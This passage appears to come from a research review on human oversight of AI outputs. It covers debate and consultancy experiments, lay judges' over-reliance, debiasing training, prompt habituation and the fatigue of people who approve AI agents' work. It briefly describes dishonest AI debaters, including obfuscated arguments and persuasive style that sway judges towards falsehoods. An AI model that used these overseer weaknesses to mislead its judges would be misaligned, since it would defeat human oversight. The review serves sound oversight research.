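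One likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote the research questions, so their quality depended on the knowledge of the model that had made the mistakes. For the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged which questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. On average, they chose only 39% of the questions, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Each set contained at least one useful question, but a layperson had no good way to tell which questions were useful.

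These participants looked for evidence, so the problem can't just be that they didn't look. They may have looked mainly for evidence that supported the model's answer, or they may not have understood the legal and medical sources well enough to recognise an objection to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone in both groups saw the answer before starting research.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. This suggests that useful evidence could probably be found, at least by unusually able searchers. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made people in the main experiment less accurate.

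Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the two simple methods they tried, with lay judges and two-option questions. They didn't test a debate with several rounds, and they write that experts or easier questions might give different results. They don't take their findings as evidence against scalable oversight in general.

### People who already knew the answer

Earlier work had been more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Because Recchia and colleagues took the techniques they taught from that experiment, they examined its transcripts to see why it had worked.

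Half of the experiment used exam questions that test factual knowledge. On these questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, people who sent no messages did best.

People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, so the numbers don't prove that conversation did harm. But people could produce the same numbers without any skill in judging AI outputs, by answering alone when they know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

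Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answer to a fifth of them for certain. If the model is also right on 75% of the questions the person knows, this strategy yields

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 75% = 80%

The person and the model together beat the model alone by five points, although the person hasn't found any flaws in the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model has all the person's information, so the result may be weak evidence about the overseers this kind of oversight is meant for.

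The other half of the experiment used questions about long stories that people didn't have time to read in full. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to the number of messages, and people could hardly have known the answers in advance. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for the success here. The reanalysis therefore weakens only half of the original evidence.

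### Having a model make the opposing case

If overseers can't find the evidence against an answer, a model could find it for them. In the simplest version, the AI lists reasons why its own answer may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such lists reduced over-reliance compared with explanations that only supported the answer. It proposes showing these lists when the user's trust is high, so that they don't add to the doubts of users who already trust the AI too little. The experiment with contrastive explanations of factual claims showed that this risk is real.

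Debate is a more ambitious version, in which two models argue for different answers over several rounds and a judge picks the winner. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In the ibuprofen example, one model would argue that the combination is fine, and the other would point out the risk to the kidneys. The first might reply that taking an occasional tablet differs from daily use. The rater no longer needs to know about the risk beforehand, but still has to decide how much weight to give that reply. So the debaters find the evidence, but debate still depends on people weighing arguments well and on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

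Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In 2019, Irving and Askell argued that its success depends on human judges, whose biases might keep the true side from winning, and that researchers should test this with people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer reading-comprehension questions, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues got better results when the debaters had access to a text that the judge couldn't see.

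Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, an opponent has an incentive to point that evidence out.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

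Two recent experiments tested people who already held views on the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with one or two AI advisers. They could ask the advisers questions.

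Carro and colleagues used less heated subjects, such as quantum computers and supersonic passenger planes, and selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person read only one debate or had only one consultancy session.

| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
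| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy on the COVID-19 claims overall, but for sceptics the five-point gap in final accuracy wasn't significant (p = 0.2). The advantage is therefore well established only for people with mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement, but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, 53 of its 92 members were right, which isn't clearly better than guessing. Two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit. Discussing the debate with other people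 then made the two further groups more confident but no more accurate.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell by two or three points. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

### Beating an adviser that is wrong half the time

Researchers have good reason to make the consultant wrong half the time, since this gives them as many wrong answers to study as right ones and imitates a model that can't be trusted. But it also makes debate look good, because the alternative is so often wrong. In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, and in about half of them the judge gave up the right answer. Debate avoided much of this damage. That is useful if the alternative is an adviser who is right no more than half the time,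 but most people who use AI have one that is usually right.

The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a right consultant and in 37% of those with a wrong one. If a consultant is right with probability a, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

Judges in a debate always hear both sides, so their accuracy stays at 70% in this calculation.

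| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy with the consultant | Accuracy from accepting every answer | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (as in the experiment) | 60% | 49% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate no longer makes people more accurate than a consultant does once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. This calculation is rough because people would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. That extra trust would further raise their accuracy when the consultant is good, but make them worse at catching its errors.

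Open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it considers right, is the harder comparison. When Recchia and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no publicly reported test in which any oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues' newer results don't fill that gap, because their consultant also argued for assigned answers.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether weak language models judge better when a second model argues against the first model's preferred answer. The second model gave no consistent advantage overall. It made judges more accurate when the first model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, but making judges more suspicious of the first model would also do this.

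Simply accepting the AI's answer is also a hard baseline to beat. Five commercial language models correctly answered between 85% and 93% of the questions from Carro and colleagues without reading any debate. A person who had copied one model's answers would have done far better than the people who read a debate and decided for themselves. But copying provides no oversight, and it fails completely if the model is trying to mislead, so a developer might accept some loss of accuracy to catch a dishonest model.

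Overseers also usually know or can guess the model's own answer. In a debate experiment, the judge sees two models on an equal footing. In practice, someone checking a model's safety analysis knows which side the model is on and may lean towards it before the debate starts. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing this by showing judges the model's usual answer first.

### Whether the truth is easier to defend

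In both debate experiments the true side won more often than the false one, but the false side still persuaded 30% of the judges of COVID-19 claims and about 41% of those who read about science and technology. People who started with a false belief about the general topic were right 20% of the time before a debate and 44% afterwards, so they still chose the false answer more than half the time after a capable model had explained why it was wrong.

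The advantage of the truth may also depend on which model is arguing. Current models are trained to be honest, which may weaken their arguments when researchers assign them a false position. A model trained only to win debates might defend a false position better. Arguments can also succeed for reasons unrelated to their content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasive style shifted people's verdicts towards whichever side used it.

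Theorists have identified a deeper problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater offers an argument so long and complicated that it must contain a mistake somewhere, but the honest opponent can't find it. The opponent can only say that the conclusion is wrong, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a correct argument. The judge can't tell the two situations apart, even with better judgement.

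*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules for debate that provably avoid this problem for "sufficiently stable" questions, roughly those where small errors in judging the individual steps don't change the final answer. It also proves that no rules can do better without further assumptions about the human judgements used to settle the debate. Only experiments can show whether real questions are stable enough and whether people judge the individual steps well enough.

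### Evidence without a verdict

In both debate and consultancy, people weigh arguments by a skilled advocate. The AI can instead collect the evidence and leave out its conclusions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with paid raters who checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate.

An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, more than the raters were. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

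The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People decided only about 15% of the sentences, so a two-point gain overall means a large improvement on those.

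This result suggests that people can weigh evidence reasonably well when nobody has told them what to conclude. It is consistent with the failure of the research questions, because those participants had already read GPT-4's answer and had to find the sources themselves. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A quotation from a reliable website can show whether a sentence gives the right date, but someone with no legal training can rarely decide a case from a passage in a legal textbook.

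For harder work, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes breaking the judgement into small checks. The overseer accepts a claim based only on the checks it passes, however persuasive the model is. The method's guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the overseer makes a mistake in carrying it out.

Suppose a check lets half of all false claims through, and people make a mistake on one check in ten. A false claim then survives a single check at most 60% of the time, and five independent checks at most

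0.6⁵ = 8%

of the time. But if one failed check is enough to reject a claim, human mistakes could also cause the rejection of up to

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

of the true ones. The method therefore works well only if each check is one that the overseer can carry out almost without fail.

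## Whether the effects last and transfer

An overseer who does a check almost perfectly in a one-hour experiment may do it carelessly after a month. Most of the experiments on prompts, warnings and forcing steps lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the benefit would last in a real job.

Training and prompts can fail in different ways. Someone who takes a course on confirmation bias has to remember it months later (retention) and apply it to work the course never mentioned (transfer). A prompt is on the screen at every judgement, so raters don't have to remember it. But they may stop thinking about a question they have answered many times, and the prompt may not suit outputs unlike the ones researchers tested it on. Good results for training therefore don't show that a prompt will keep working.

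### Training after two weeks or more

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed the research on whether debiasing lasts. They screened 52 articles and kept 12, all of which measured bias at least 14 days after the intervention. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, and none tested a question shown at the moment of judgement.

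To count as transfer, people had to behave better in a realistic situation that differed from the training in setting, subject and type of problem, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. Doing well on new test questions of a familiar kind did not count, and neither did people's own reports that the training had helped. Only one study met this standard.

Most of the games still reduced bias at the later test, in some cases after 12 weeks. But Korteling and colleagues concluded there was not enough evidence that such interventions would substantially improve real-life decisions. They also considered two weeks a lenient test of retention and called for studies lasting at least a year.

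*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two of the game experiments. In the first, 243 people either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both taught people about confirmation bias and two other biases. The game also had players make decisions that tend to provoke the biases, then told them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems. The second experiment, with 238 people, used a new game and video about anchoring and two other biases. Participants took a bias test before the training, right after it, and online 8 weeks later (12 weeks in the second experiment). About 80% completed the last test.

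| Reduction in bias (Cohen's d) | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring, game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Anchoring, video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The game's effect on confirmation bias fell by nearly half in two months but was still sizable by the usual convention, which treats 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Korteling and colleagues discount the anchoring results because answers to the questions meant to measure anchoring were too weakly correlated with one another.

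The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test three times. In another study that Korteling and colleagues review, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were also less biased eight weeks later, though the games had a larger effect. The experiments' comparison between the game and the training video is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people at random. The game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, although people who had watched the video were better at recognising the biases and telling them apart straight afterwards. Practice and feedback may therefore matter more than knowing what a bias is called.

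The game taught players about three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test. Eight weeks later, their scores had improved on the other three as well. This is hopeful, but the test was a questionnaire, and Korteling and colleagues would not count better scores on a questionnaire as transfer.

### A decision to race

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the study that met their standard. Business students in Paris could sign up to play the detective game about confirmation bias. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses, taught by different staff. Nobody told them the two were connected.

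In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and decides whether to enter a race or withdraw at a large cost. The engine has failed before, and at that morning's low temperature it is almost certain to fail again. To see this, students have to compare a graph of the races where the engine failed with a graph of the races where it didn't. Someone who looks only at the failures finds no clear link with temperature, and racing then looks like the better choice because of the prize money. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

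Of the 108 students who solved the case without having played the training game, 72.2% made the bad decision to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played it. In a class of 100, the training would have prevented about 13 bad decisions, but most students would still have chosen to race.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to choose the worse option, but the percentages they report work out to 19%. The publisher's abstract also gives 19%. Korteling and colleagues mistake the 19% for the share of students who benefited and call it too low to be substantial. The actual difference is even smaller, at 13 students in 100.

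The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than the overall result. Among students who had played the game up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier, which was not a significant difference. But the second group had only 57 students, and in a simple test they did not differ significantly from the untrained students either (p is about 0.23). The effect may have lasted six weeks or mostly disappeared.

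Students chose their own training dates, so the better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students did score higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case. In this group, 48.0% of trained students and 72.7% of untrained students chose to race, a larger gap than in the full sample. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the trained students had played too recently for the comparison to show whether the effect lasts.

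Korteling and colleagues suspect that students had learned the trick of looking for evidence against a hypothesis whenever somebody presented one. They doubt that this would reduce the broader habit of favouring what one already believes. The students' written reasons don't fit this explanation very well. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They seem to have become less attached to the obvious answer without finding more objections to it. However, students may have thought of these reasons afterwards to justify their decisions.

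A bigger problem for oversight is that the only right answer in the case is to withdraw. Training that simply made students more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident, but that confidence did not explain their choices. A second case, in which racing was the better choice, would have directly tested whether the training only made students more cautious.

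### Short lessons about AI

Lessons on how language models work and why they make mistakes are closer to an overseer's job than a detective game is. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. About half spent an average of four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

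| | Full lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Sensitivity (d'), calculated from these averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The increase in false rejections was significant (p = 0.025), but the difference in missed errors was not. Pupils who had read the lesson made worse decisions overall, even though half of the recommendations were wrong and extra suspicion should usually help when that many are wrong. The groups were too small to establish that the lesson reduced sensitivity, but there is no sign that the lesson increased it.

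Puppart and Aru cite earlier studies with better results, including one in which a five-minute text reduced both missed errors and false rejections. The effect of a short text may depend on its content or the task. In Puppart and Aru's own experiment, pupils were tested minutes after reading the lesson, so forgetting does not explain the disappointing result.

A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging whether a question was clear enough to put to a chatbot, whether the reply was satisfactory and whether to ask again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems on subjects the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot,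 and half of the suggestions left out important details.

Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They used nearly as many of the good questions (74.4% compared with 79.2%). This suggests that they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious, although the workshop's effects on the two kinds of question did not differ significantly. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They also judged its replies more accurately.

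This is a modest case of transfer because the subjects were new, though pupils knew they were in an exercise about using a chatbot. Classes attended the workshop according to school timetables, so those that attended may have differed from the others beforehand. Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the later session. Two days is too short to show that the effects last, and the researchers call for longer studies.

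The workshop and the detective game both included practice, while the Estonian text only gave information. A company training its raters should therefore probably have them judge outputs with known answers and tell them how they did. Unless a trial shows that the benefit lasts beyond a few weeks, the company would have to repeat the training.

### A question for the thousandth time

A rater who labels 80 pairs a day answers a fixed prompt for the thousandth time in the middle of the third week. On the first day, having to write down two reasons why the preferred answer might be worse leads the rater to notice that answer A doesn't mention the kidneys. By the third week, the rater may be typing "a bit long, could be clearer" under every pair, which completes the form but means the prompt no longer has any effect. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that fades with repetition.

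Researchers have rarely designed trials to detect whether people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, and only 51 dealt with this possibility. Poonsiriwong and colleagues likewise say the favourable evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single-shot decisions.

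A similar problem in medicine is called alert fatigue. Clinicians who see many automated alerts start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Wang and Baiocchi cite medical studies of alert fatigue, but their own contribution is a mathematical scenario of how it would distort a trial, which doesn't measure how quickly people tire. Raters might tire of a fixed prompt faster than clinicians tire of alerts, because the prompt appears on every output, suspicious or not.

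*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated reminders on people who use AI. The researchers gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second model checked each reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. For the first week, the extension recorded its findings without showing them. In the second week, it put a coloured label under each reply, which users could click to read about any problem. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour.

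The extension flagged 1,537 replies in the second week, or about 34 per person, which is fewer than the pairs the rater above labels in a day. Participants could also earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the labels, so they had a reason to keep looking at them that ordinary users lack. One week under these conditions is too short to measure habituation. The lack of a clear change in behaviour is still a concern, because people can feel more alert without checking more.

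In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), people exercised with the help of AI-generated simulations of their future selves. Their performance held up over four weeks, but after two weeks their rate of improvement began to converge with a control group's, and they reported getting used to the simulations. The study had 31 participants and tested an unrelated activity, so it can't predict when raters will tire of a debiasing prompt. But it suggests that a one-week trial could overstate the prompt's benefit.

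Raters might instead learn to ask the question themselves, so that the company could eventually remove the prompt. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) provides some indirect evidence against this. Talking with an AI helped people judge false news while it was available, but they did not adopt its methods or build lasting skill. However, the AI argued for its conclusions, which may teach people less than a question they have to answer themselves.

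A prompt also has to work on new kinds of output. Cognitive forcing helped somewhat with photographs of meals but not with psychiatric emergencies, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another. A prompt may also become unsuitable because it has succeeded. Suppose raters answer a question about length for six months, and the developer trains a new model on their labels. The new model no longer pads its answers, but raters who still see the question keep looking for padding and mark down answers that are long for good reason.

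### Fatigue and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. In its account, agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who no longer do the work themselves gradually forget how. This is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some parts of the claim than for others.

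The evidence that people take shortcuts is fairly direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence that repeated approvals cause fatigue comes partly from users' own accounts, which make the problem believable but can't establish how many more errors a tired user misses.

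The evidence on lost skill mostly concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who judged its work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had briefly worked with an AI's help gave up sooner and did worse when they worked without it. The paper leaves open whether the effect builds up over months. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* mentions a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using an AI tool. Wang and Baiocchi think the evidence on lost skill is at an early stage and that even how to measure the loss is an open question.

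Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, developers train on those approvals, and later systems produce smoother summaries that are even easier to approve. Each step is plausible, and biased labels can affect a trained model, but nobody has yet tested the full loop.

If overseers do lose skill, debiasing prompts will become less useful even for people who answer them conscientiously. A programmer can list ways a refund might go wrong because they have written refund code. After two years of only approving an agent's code, they may think of fewer.

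Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers use questions much like debiasing prompts, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", at high-stakes moments. They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal when an overseer has stopped looking. They point out that many of these measures, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. Because questions do depend on it, they may work worst for tired overseers, who need them most.

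### A trial with raters at work

To learn whether a prompt keeps working, a company would have to test it for at least two months on raters doing their normal jobs. It should randomly assign the prompt to raters, not to outputs. Showing each rater the prompt on a random half of the outputs would be cheap, but someone who has just answered the prompt's question may ask it again on the next output, even when the prompt isn't shown. The comparison would then understate the prompt's benefit. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this kind of design gives a biased estimate if performance steadily rises or falls with exposure.

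Wang and Baiocchi define several effects for trials of an algorithm's advice, and their definitions also fit a debiasing prompt. The invented figures below show how the company could measure these effects in the eighth week.

| Group | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the prompt | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Sees it for the first time in week 8 | 60% | 8% | 1.66 |
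| Has seen it since week 1 | 46% | 7% | 1.38 |
| Saw it in weeks 1 to 7, but not in week 8 | 38% | 5% | 1.34 |

The immediate effect is the difference between raters who are new to the prompt and those who never see it, here 20 percentage points more errors caught. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and new ones, here a loss of 14 points. They add up to the total effect:

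20 − 14 = 6 percentage points

In this example, long-term users still catch more errors than raters without the prompt, but their sensitivity is no higher. They have lost the earlier gain in discernment and are now only somewhat stricter. Researchers would not have found this in a one-day trial, or in a longer one that counted only missed errors.

The last group is used to measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect: how people perform after losing the help, compared with people who never had it. If raters had learned to ask the question themselves, this group would catch more than the 40% of errors caught without any prompt. In the example it catches slightly less than 40%, perhaps because raters had come to rely on the reminder.

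Comparing the first week with the eighth would not separate these effects, because raters gain experience and the outputs change. Wang and Baiocchi recommend having different people start and stop using the prompts at every point in the trial, which would show how fast the benefit fades. An eight-week trial with weekly changes would need 16 groups. A company with fewer raters could change the groups only two or three times. It should also add a group that pauses for the same length of time without being asked a question.

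To measure errors, the company would hide outputs with known answers, some right and some wrong, in the normal work. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 46%, each group would have to judge about 1,060 wrong outputs, and in practice more, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. With 50 raters in a group, each would have to see at least 21 planted errors that week. For a rater who judges 400 outputs a week, that is about 5% of the work. Planting that many errors could double the share of wrong outputs and make raters more watchful than usual. With 200 raters in a group, five or six planted errors each would be enough.

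Halfway through, a random half of each group would move to a different kind of output, for example from medical answers to computer code. A separately chosen random half of each group would start judging a newer model. Changing the task and the model independently would show which, if either, stops the prompt from working. It would also split each group into four, so the company would need still more raters to get a clear answer for each combination.

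The company should report both kinds of error, the share of wrong outputs, and the time per judgement for every group, before and after the change. For preference labelling, the hidden items would be pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. Raters should know that hidden items exist, but the company should not base anyone's pay on the scores during the trial, because it would then be testing accountability as well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without judging better.

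Another group could see the prompt on a random tenth of its outputs. If those raters still gave the question some thought in the eighth week, the company could show the prompt less often and save most of the time it takes.
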